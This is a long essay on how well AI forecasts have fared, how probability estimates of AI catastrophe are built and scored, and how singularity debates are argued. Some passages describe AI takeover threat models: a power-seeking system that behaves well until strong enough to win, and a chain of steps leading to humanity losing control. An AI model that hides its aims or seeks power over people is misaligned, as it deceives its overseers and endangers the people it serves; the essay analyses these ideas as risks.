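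The psychologist Steven Pinker's predictions about AI are harder to score because he never named a date or a ceiling. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes his remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023 and reads them as failed predictions that AI would not get much more intelligent than it was at the time. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's elementary mistakes. In 2023 he noted that chatbots could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

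Alexander is an opponent and picked the quotations, but later progress in AI counts against these two. GPT-4 corrected many of the elementary mistakes, and the length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially for years. Pinker could reply that "exponentially" needs a unit, that task length is only one choice, and that his main claim was about what intelligence is. He has a point about the unit, but without one his remark is too vague to be refuted or credited as a correct prediction.

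Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of today's methods, has been more specific. He pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if somebody puts down two and then adds another. In March 2022 he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A year later, GPT-4 could answer the trophy question correctly. When Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon greatly advance mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", as Todd recalls. Within sixteen months AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

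Marcus has done better at predicting dates. At the start of 2025 he predicted that the year would end without AGI, while Musk expected AI smarter than any human by then. In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. AI now produces many proofs in that form, but it seems unlikely to manage the cooking task soon.

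The sceptics in this group made much the same mistake. They usually described the limits of the AI of their day accurately, but assumed that those limits were inherent in the method. Sceptics who doubt only the date or the speed have not made it. Those who said in 2000 that the Singularity would not come by 2010 were right, though few people remember them for it.

### Forecasters without a side

A better test of the two outlooks comes from people who gave probabilities in advance and did not choose the questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on the threats in question and others "superforecasters", who had an outstanding record of predicting world events. By 2025 it could settle 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had considered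 four results in AI that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both far worse than if they had said 50 per cent.

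The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so the table shows something closer to one large misjudgement than to four. The people with the best general record still erred in the sceptical direction. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' figures a 1-in-500 chance.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they did not generally underestimate technological progress. Assuming that nothing will change, or that the current trend will continue, takes no expertise, but either rule was more accurate than most individual forecasters. The median forecast of all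 participants was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but still no more accurate than assuming that the trend would continue.

Forecasts made since then have also mostly underestimated AI's progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI's prospects and thought in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, joined an expert panel that year. He predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. It had solved 94 per cent by September. He also gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous open problem of the Millennium Prize class by the end of 2027. Hardly anybody in either camp foresaw AI's progress in mathematics in 2026. Todd finds that only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

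People who expect AGI soon did fairly well at predicting a single year of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified (88 per cent against an actual 81) and too low for a test of hacking skill (62 against 82). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of 16 billion dollars, about half the actual 30.4 billion. These results don't show that they are better than the superforecasters, since predicting one year ahead is much easier than predicting three.

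### Ways to get the score wrong

Whether a prediction came true often depends on how strictly one reads it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous online scorecard, had settled five well-known forecasts by August and counted four as misses. These included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would overtake radiologists within five years, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But Altman had written only that agents "may" do so, which would not be false even if they didn't.

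The ledger's verdict on the company heads is the opposite of Todd's, partly because the two measure different things. On a pass-or-fail test, Amodei was wrong, because his deadline passed before his prediction came true. Measured by delay, his forecast was only about a year too early, since Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code by the middle of 2026. Pass or fail is the right test for somebody who had to act by the date, but delay is a better measure of whether the forecaster understood where things were going. A writer who uses one test for believers and the other for sceptics can make either side look foolish. *AI 2027* has done well so far by the more lenient test of delay, but by the same test Modis deserves credit for predicting that internet use would slow down.

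People who grade predictions also have a stake in the results. Kurzweil gave himself about twice the score that outsiders gave him. The AI Futures Project also grades its own predictions, but it publishes its figures, and in February it chose the less flattering of two averages. It weighted every category equally and reported a pace of 65 per cent. If it had weighted every prediction equally, it could have reported 75 or 84 per cent.

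Hindsight is the biggest problem in judging these predictions, because people remember forecasts that came true or failed spectacularly. Suppose that a hundred people had each written a detailed scenario in 2021, and that each scenario had a 5 per cent chance of looking right in 2025. About five of the writers would now seem prescient, and nobody would be discussing the other ninety-five. Kokotajlo's scenario deserves more credit than this suggests, because few people wrote anything comparable, but one success is still a small sample. It is also easy to pick only the forecasts that support one's view. Floridi criticised Eric Schmidt for passing on a forecast that failed, and Todd praises him for one that succeeded, but an honest count includes both.

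### What a good record cannot test

The believers' recent successes have mostly been in predicting benchmarks, revenue and the spread of coding agents. Skill at these forecasts may not carry over to their more alarming claims about an intelligence explosion and human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between how well participants did on settled questions and how worried they were about extinction. Among Epoch AI's volunteers, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

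Nor does the fact that people are still here count for much against the pessimists. Take one forecaster who in 2022 gave a 20 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, and another who gave 1 per cent. If both spread the risk evenly over the period, the first expected humanity to survive the next four years with a probability of 98.9 per cent and the second with 99.95 per cent. Having survived them, we have almost no reason to prefer one to the other. (Somebody who had been sure of extinction by 2026 would of course be refuted.)

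An intelligence explosion is easier to test, because it should leave traces before it is complete. The *AI 2027* predictions assessed so far cover years in which, in its scenario, people still do most of the research. The date has not yet arrived for its distinctive prediction, that AI will take over the research and reach superintelligence within months, and correctly extending a trend does not show that it will accelerate. Williams accepts that the believers have been right about the direction of AI, but argues that this leaves open how fast and how far it will go.

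If AI has not replaced human researchers at a leading company by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed it down, Kokotajlo and his colleagues will have been wrong about an outcome they now call likely. The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030, the last year of Vinge's window. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

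## When is high confidence about an unprecedented event justified?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing how well experts predict, noticed early on that many experts' forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong. He therefore tied each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and waited. The economist Tim Harford (2026) finds this method difficult to apply to AI. He writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" if the prediction is the death of all humans.

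### What a confident forecast costs

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 95 in every hundred of the claims she holds at 95 per cent prove true. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, gives her a reason to aim for this:

| Forecast | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

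Forecasting 95 per cent instead of 60 lowers the penalty by about 0.16 when the event happens and raises it by 0.54 when it doesn't. The bolder forecast therefore has a lower average penalty only if such events happen more than 77.5 per cent of the time. More generally, for events that happen with frequency *q*, the average penalty for forecasting *p* is (*p* − *q*)² higher than for forecasting *q*.

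Checking whether a forecaster is well calibrated takes many forecasts. Someone who makes twenty forecasts with 95 per cent confidence should get about one wrong. But a forecaster who is right only 80 per cent of the time has a 7 per cent chance of getting at most one wrong and so looking well calibrated.

A single event gives much less information than a long record of forecasts, and it gives more when a bold forecast fails than when one succeeds. Suppose a bold forecaster gives superintelligence by 2040 a 95 per cent chance and a cautious one gives it 60. If it arrives, the bold forecaster will have given that outcome only about 1.6 times the probability the cautious one did, but if it doesn't, the cautious forecaster will have given that outcome eight times the probability the bold one did (40 per cent against 5). Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen,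 so only the pessimists can ever lose points.

People can check forecasts of smaller disasters, and the results may help them judge forecasts of larger ones. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems predict how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 per cent.

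Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the same physics governs both. This kind of extrapolation may not work for AI takeover. A system that wanted power and could plan ahead would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, so years without small takeovers would not be very reassuring. Extrapolating from small incidents looks more promising for AI accidents and misuse.

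### How the structure of an argument sets the number

Since scoring can't settle the matter, people look at the arguments, and the way an author lays out an argument can determine how much confidence seems justified. If a conclusion needs six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 26 per cent chance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reasoned this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which assigns a probability to each premise of an argument for catastrophe by 2070. He relied less on recursive self-improvement than most earlier writers did.

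| Step, assuming all the steps above it | Carlsmith's figure |
| --- | --- |
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that looks attractive to release | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
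| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10. The result is sensitive to small changes of opinion: changing each of Carlsmith's 40 per cent answers to 60 raises it to nearly 12 per cent, and few people could justify choosing 40 over 60.

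Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusts estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to start, explains why with an example from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance at each, and so at most about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25 per cent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

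Silver knew that each probability had to assume success at the earlier stages. But according to Arbital, people can't imagine how much an unexpected success would change their minds, and they overlook other routes to the same result. For example, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. Because people prefer to assign middling probabilities, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

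A made-up case shows how large the error can be when people imagine each step on its own. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is easy, so that each of six steps has a 95 per cent chance of success, or hard, so that each has a 65 per cent chance. Each step on its own then has an 80 per cent chance, and multiplying the six together gives 26 per cent. But the true chance that all six succeed is 41 per cent, because each success is evidence that the world is easy. After five successes, the sixth step has a 91 per cent chance.

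Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls dividing an outcome into stages "a doomed methodology". The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so any errors come from the inputs. But his warning still applies to anyone who adds stages freely. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto a slightly different set of claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A reader who added this as a seventh step with a probability of 80 per cent would cut the total by a fifth, even though Carlsmith's requirement that the AI understand its situation already covers most of it.

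By contrast, an outcome looks likely when any one of many routes could lead to it. If ten independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. But routes to disaster are rarely independent. Suppose that all ten require somebody to build a superintelligence nobody can control, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and that each route then has a 50 per cent chance of leading to disaster. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one leads to disaster can't exceed 20 per cent.

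Nate Soares has argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needs six and each has an 80 per cent chance, humanity has a 26 per cent chance of surviving. The same arithmetic makes disaster 26 or 74 per cent likely, depending on which outcome the author divides into steps. Either estimate depends on whether each step is necessary. A few of Carlsmith's steps may not be, since a careless developer could release a dangerous system even if safe ones were easy to build.

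Yudkowsky and Soares use both structures in their 2025 book. A superintelligence could defeat humanity in many ways, which is a good reason to expect it to win a conflict. But this has no bearing on the argument's other steps, which concern the superintelligence's goals and learning from failures.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Even a perfect calculation inside an argument leaves out the chance that the argument is unsound. Scott Alexander pressed this point in an early LessWrong post on confidence "inside and outside an argument". Suppose an argument makes its conclusion 99 per cent likely, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it contains a serious mistake, and that without it you would give the conclusion 30 per cent. Your overall confidence should be:

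0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.92

Strengthening the argument hardly helps. If it proved its conclusion with certainty, the total probability would rise only to 93 per cent. Even then, reaching 99 per cent would require the chance of a serious mistake to be below about 1.4 per cent.

Sceptics should apply the same correction. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000, but the sceptic sees a 10 per cent chance that the argument is unsound and would put the risk at 5 per cent if it were. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be about 0.5 per cent, fifty times higher than the argument alone implies. Nick Bostrom has written that such error "often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks". The correction moves the most confident estimates on both sides towards the middle, where those of most AI researchers already are.

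The 10 per cent is the weak point, because an argument cannot establish the probability that it is itself mistaken. One can only estimate that probability from how often similar arguments have failed.

### Inside and outside views

Taking the outside view means asking how similar cases turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned its value in the 1970s, when he was writing a school textbook with a team in Israel. Everyone on the team, including a colleague who knew the field, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked this colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

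Forecasting from similar past cases works well for textbook projects because people agree on which cases are similar, but they disagree about this for superintelligence. A sceptic may compare it with past predictions of the world's end or transformation, nearly all of which failed, although nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Others compare it with electricity, which took decades to change the economy, or with the few great jumps in economic growth that Robin Hanson studies. A pessimist may choose the arrival of human beings, which was bad for most other large animals. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" because each side can always answer with a reference class that supports its own view.

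Tetlock thinks even unusual events belong to some class of similar ones. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed likely to in 2015, but forecasters could still look at past failed negotiations or treaty withdrawals. AI is a harder case, but only in degree.

Near-certainty about an unprecedented event can be justified if well-tested knowledge covers it. As Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, they measured the neutrons with each added layer and could calculate which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining. The measurements left little doubt about what would happen. The growth model of self-improving AI has a similar threshold, but estimates of r fall on both sides of it. There is no comparable measurement of what a superintelligence would want.

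Singularitarian claims therefore warrant different levels of confidence. Chalmers's reasons justify high confidence that machines could in principle match human intelligence. Forecasts of AI's abilities a year ahead can draw on steady trends. Near-certainty about how fast an intelligence explosion would go, or how it would end, has neither kind of support.

### Should people defer to their peers?

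Any confident view about AI is one that many experts disagree with, and philosophers have long discussed how to respond to such disagreement. In an example by David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets 43 dollars while the other gets 45. They are equally good at arithmetic and neither was distracted. Each ought to become much less sure of their own answer, even the one who is right.

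If people who disagree about AI are equally well placed to judge, nobody should be close to certain in either direction. Yudkowsky rejects this in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which attacks what he calls modest epistemology, the habit of always deferring to experts or average opinion. He argues that people should look at incentives instead. An amateur can't expect to beat the stock market, where anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. But Yudkowsky thought he could tell that the Bank of Japan's policy was too tight, because its officials lost nothing personally by being wrong. The bank later loosened its policy and the economy improved.

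Yudkowsky is right that expert opinion deserves deference only where its errors get corrected. Nothing has yet corrected AI researchers' opinions about extinction, and many researchers have barely thought about the question. But nothing has corrected Yudkowsky's opinions either, so his argument removes a reason to defer to the researchers without adding a reason to trust him.

### Critics from nearby

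Some of the most useful criticism of Yudkowsky's confidence has come from people who share many of his concerns. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. He thought the disaster it described depended on many more specific assumptions than its staff realised. He also doubted their belief that they were unusually rational, because they had few achievements that outsiders could check.

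Karnofsky questioned the assumption that advanced AI would be an agent, acting on its own to reach a goal. He thought it could be a tool, like a map program that finds the best route and leaves the driving to the user. This objection is weaker now that companies sell AI agents to customers who want the work done as well as planned. Karnofsky later came to see AI as one of the greatest risks, and the foundation he led gave money to the institute under its new name. His complaint about unchecked confidence still applies, because it didn't depend on the distinction between tools and agents.

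In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier dramatic forecasts because he thought effective altruists were giving Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk too much weight. Around 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to destroy humanity by default. Garfinkel also included Yudkowsky's early hopes for his own institute's AI, and the forecast he defended against Hanson in 2008 that a single AI project would leap ahead with little computing power.

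Yudkowsky made several of these forecasts when he was young, and a fair count would also credit him with taking AI seriously long before most experts did. Garfinkel's conclusion holds despite these objections because it is modest. He wanted people to keep reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but to judge them for themselves instead of adopting his confidence. Someone who finds the arguments only moderately convincing has no good reason to accept a 95 per cent estimate because Yudkowsky did.

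### Are the numbers fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no one's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI should influence governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a reliable model or personal judgement. AI extinction has no close precedents. It also can't be modelled reliably, as asteroid impacts can, because AI's future depends on technology and politics instead of simple physics. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

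The skeptics' best evidence against high confidence is how much forecasts vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while the median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but hardly any changed their minds.

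Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't settle who is right, because exaggerating small risks barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The two differ only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent. Few events are that unlikely, and the Brier penalty for overestimating them is at most 0.01², or 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

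That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 80,000 questions would be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 per cent. So a test can detect exaggeration of small risks, at least for ordinary rare events such as particular accidents. But nobody knows whether skill at predicting accidents carries over to predicting extinction.

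Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters' estimates are too high. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 per cent, scoring rules reward her for giving the mean, about 3.4 per cent, although her middle guess is 0.1 per cent. This is a fair warning about how to read such figures, but the mean is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on protection, because most of the expected harm comes from the cases where the risk is high.

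Listeners may also mistake a guess for a measurement. Valentine, a LessWrong writer who sympathises with the researchers, raises this objection in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (2026). Among rationalists, "a 20 per cent chance that AI kills everyone" means roughly that it seems unlikely but far from impossible. Most people know probabilities mainly from weather forecasts and surgery odds, so they assume that an expert has followed some established procedure. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts the chance of losing everything at 0.05 per cent and later admits to having guessed, which would anger the client even if the guess was sincere.

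Others find the numbers suspicious for the same reason. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces an interview with Steven Pinker by asking where "those precise-sounding estimates" of the odds of extinction come from. Few people can interpret such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent.

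Defenders reply that declining to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A government that refuses to spend a billion pounds to halve the risk of a trillion-pound disaster must, if it is acting consistently, think the risk is below 0.2 per cent, even if it never states a figure. Stating a number also makes it easier to criticise. Pinker could not have pointed out that Alexander considers human extinction by AI likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination if Alexander hadn't said how likely he thought extinction was.

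Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can in principle give probabilities for unique events, but they object that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on a guess that reasonable people can reject. Yet they also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can forecast the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader answered that policies should also help if it is high.

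An estimate of p(doom) usually includes the effect of whatever people will do to prevent disaster, a problem that better data would not solve. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers could deflect it, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but this would be no reason to cancel the mission. A government needs to know the risk with and without a given measure, and a single p(doom) provides neither figure.

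The numbers are therefore useful for showing how far people disagree and for holding them to what they said, but they can't support a cost-benefit calculation to the nearest per cent. Harford adds that people can forecast accurately and still ask the wrong question. He retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

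### Doubting the speed but not the direction

Dan Williams defends a form of scepticism that drops most of the claims sceptics have got wrong. In his November 2026 essay, he describes the "superintelligence perspective" as three predictions: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, that this will soon produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that the world will change radically shortly afterwards. Each predicts a direction of change, along with its speed and scale. Williams doubts only the speed and scale, a position he calls responsible scepticism.

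Responsible sceptics, as Williams uses the term, expect slower self-improvement, more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual social change than singularitarians do. They accept that current systems can do what they already do, and they don't dismiss them as fancy autocomplete or assume that human abilities depend on some mysterious ingredient that machines can't have. Williams counts Narayanan and Pinker among these sceptics. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the position. It also calls electricity and the internet normal, so the word isn't meant to belittle AI.

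Williams argues partly from a general prior that extraordinary events are rare, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The claim here is that the largest and fastest change in history will happen within a few years. This outside view is a sensible place to start, but a prior should count for less as evidence accumulates. The superforecasters who underestimated how well AI would do at the Mathematical Olympiad were also assuming that extraordinary things rarely happen.

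Williams admits that he knows of no decisive argument for his position, so responsible sceptics must accept that the believers may be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Alexander, on the other side, similarly accepts that AI progress will level off eventually and says there is "no compelling argument" for where.

### Precaution without certainty

A serious risk can justify action long before anyone is sure of it. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives. Airlines ground a type of aircraft on far weaker evidence of a far smaller disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, similarly argues that people building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. Mowshowitz also admits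 to being very uncertain about how hard alignment will be.

The principle doesn't settle which course is cautious. Alexander also supports a global pause, but he opposes asking safety-minded companies, employees and countries to stop regardless of whether their rivals do. He doubts that a global pause will happen, and thinks that without one people will probably have to rely on the companies that take safety seriously. The two agree that the risk is high enough to act on, but they disagree about how rivals would respond.

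The argument for precaution also becomes less convincing as the probability falls. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the claim that extinction would be immeasurably bad because it would prevent all future lives. If 10¹⁶ people could still be born, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive, and a one-in-a-billion risk still means an expected loss of ten million. By this reasoning, almost any expense to prevent almost any remote danger seems justified.

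The traditional reply to Pascal is that other gods might punish belief in the wrong one. The same objection applies to arguments from tiny probabilities about AI. If halting AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity, it may have just as large a chance of destroying it, for example by delaying a defence against some future plague, and nobody can tell which chance is larger. Karnofsky added in 2011 that the less reliable an estimate is, the more one should pull it back towards what is normal for that kind of project. In a simple version of his model, if projects typically do about one unit of good or harm, and someone estimates that a new one will do 1,000 units of good but could easily be wrong by another 1,000, the best guess is only 0.001 units.

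Yudkowsky has long rejected Pascal's reasoning as a basis for working on AI, and points out that a large stake doesn't make an argument Pascalian unless the probability is also tiny. Most of the AI researchers surveyed put the risk at several per cent, which is far from tiny if they are even roughly right. One can test a proposed measure by asking whether its supporters would still want it if the risk were one in a billion. If they would, they are relying on the size of the stake alone, and the objections to Pascal's reasoning apply to theirs too.

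## How do the two sides argue?

By 2009 the computer scientist Amnon Eden and his colleagues had been studying attacks on the Singularity but still couldn't tell which arguments the critics were attacking. They ran conference sessions in 2009 and 2010, then edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection in which a known critic replies to each essay. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) lists the confusions that kept coming up.

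Some of the disagreement came from the word "Singularity". Some writers use it to mean machines overtaking people, which they usually fear, while others use it to mean people merging with machines and becoming superhuman, which they usually look forward to. Journalists mix up the two meanings.

Critics often attack the plot of the film *The Terminator*, in which a hostile AI sends robots to hunt people down, although nearly everyone who writes carefully about the risk also rejects that plot. These writers fear that an AI could harm people through indifference. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without wanting it to go extinct, and Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine turns the Earth into paperclips without hating anyone. Showing that machines won't hate people therefore doesn't answer the argument.

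Eden is less reliable on how much experts agree. He wrote that they agreed much more closely on the date of human-level AI than the headlines suggested, but in a later survey, changing only the wording moved the predicted date by 69 years.

### Sudden harm and slow harm

The press often treats Luciano Floridi and Bostrom as spokesmen for the two sides. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, compares the stories they tell. Bostrom's stories involve sudden change. In *Superintelligence* he imagines an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to win, then strikes, and he takes seriously the idea that machines could replace people as the cleverest beings on Earth within an hour or two. Floridi writes about war, hunger, pollution and injustice, and complains that people who worry about superintelligence treat these as minor nuisances.

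Simeone connects Floridi's view with "slow violence", Rob Nixon's term for environmental damage that builds up gradually and out of sight, so that few people think of it as violence. Search engines, for example, learn prejudices from what users type and repeat them as suggestions, and nobody counts the people this harms. A robot takeover makes a far better story, so it can attract more attention than it deserves.

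However, the quality of a story doesn't show whether it is true. Simeone compares the dispute to one in geology over whether slow processes or catastrophes shaped the Earth. Both sides were partly right. Rivers and glaciers shaped most landscapes slowly, but an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs. Geologists established this by finding traces of the impact, not by asking which account was more sensational.

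The stories reflect a practical disagreement about where one more person can do the most good. Bostrom agrees that world peace would be highly desirable, but he doubts a few more people would make much difference because so many already work on it. Floridi wants that effort to go into using technology to relieve present suffering. Bostrom's reasoning was stronger in 2014, when hardly anyone worked on AI safety, than it is now that governments and large companies pay people to do it.

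Nick Bostrom and Luciano Floridi agree more than their reputations suggest. Bostrom complained about "those inane Terminator pictures", and Floridi about "the curse of the airport bestseller". In 2020 Floridi asked people to treat AI as a normal technology, "neither as a miracle nor as a plague". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later named their own position "normal technology".

### Is it really a dispute about history?

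Fisher and Severini think the two camps disagree less about AI than about how technology changes societies over long periods. They point out that the believers' argument is older than the computer. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams took the growth of coal mining as evidence for a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to human thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

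According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, and science can't prove any of the answers:

1. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
2. How far ahead does it make sense to predict technology?
3. Will innovation accelerate, continue at a steady pace or stall?

They turn the third question into a comparison between the growth of innovations (I) and the growth of the bottlenecks that slow innovation (B). If I is larger than B, progress accelerates and the Singularity becomes possible. If the two are equal, progress is steady, and if B is larger, progress stagnates.

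Fisher and Severini divide both believers and sceptics into strong and weak camps. Weak sceptics such as Theodore Modis make their own long-range forecasts but predict slower progress. The strong sceptics include John Searle, who argued that a computer can't have a mind, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refuses to forecast the effects of AI more than ten years ahead. The label "strong" is confusing because it covers both Searle, who was very sure of his answer, and Acemoglu, who declines to give one.

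Their thesis works for the second question, since no experiment can tell anyone whether to look ten years ahead or a hundred. It works less well for the third, because comparing B with I is much like asking whether r is above 1, and economists are trying to measure r. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, but that decline alone doesn't rule out acceleration.

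Evidence also bears on part of the first question. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that on tasks where nobody can say clearly what a good result is, AI has to learn from how people act, and that such learning "will not lead to better than human performance". This is a claim about technology, and it will be proved wrong if AI comes to surpass people at such tasks. AI's successes in mathematics don't refute it, because a computer can check a proof. So far, METR's finding that the best models do much worse when success is hard to define fits the claim. Beliefs about history probably explain where people start in this debate, but the evidence is still relevant.

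### Strong claims and modest ones

Bostrom wrote that "if and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive", but readers can lose sight of that "if" during the long discussion of what would follow. Sam Altman included no such condition in 2021, when he called the coming future "unstoppable".

It is reasonable to plan for something that may never happen, as hospitals do when they rehearse for train crashes. Moving from "if" to "when" becomes a mistake if somebody recommends an expensive measure without saying how likely the event is. This shift can also help bring the event about because, as Fisher and Severini note, companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to get there first.

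Another common accusation is that believers retreat when challenged. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao (2021) accuses them of a "motte-and-bailey" argument. The term, taken from a type of medieval castle, describes a debater who makes a bold claim (the bailey), withdraws to a modest, more defensible one (the motte) under attack, and returns to the bold one when the critics have gone. Rao says the modest claims are about AI's real achievements, and believers take it on faith that these will add up to general intelligence. He compares this to expecting better and better aeroplanes to turn into a time machine.

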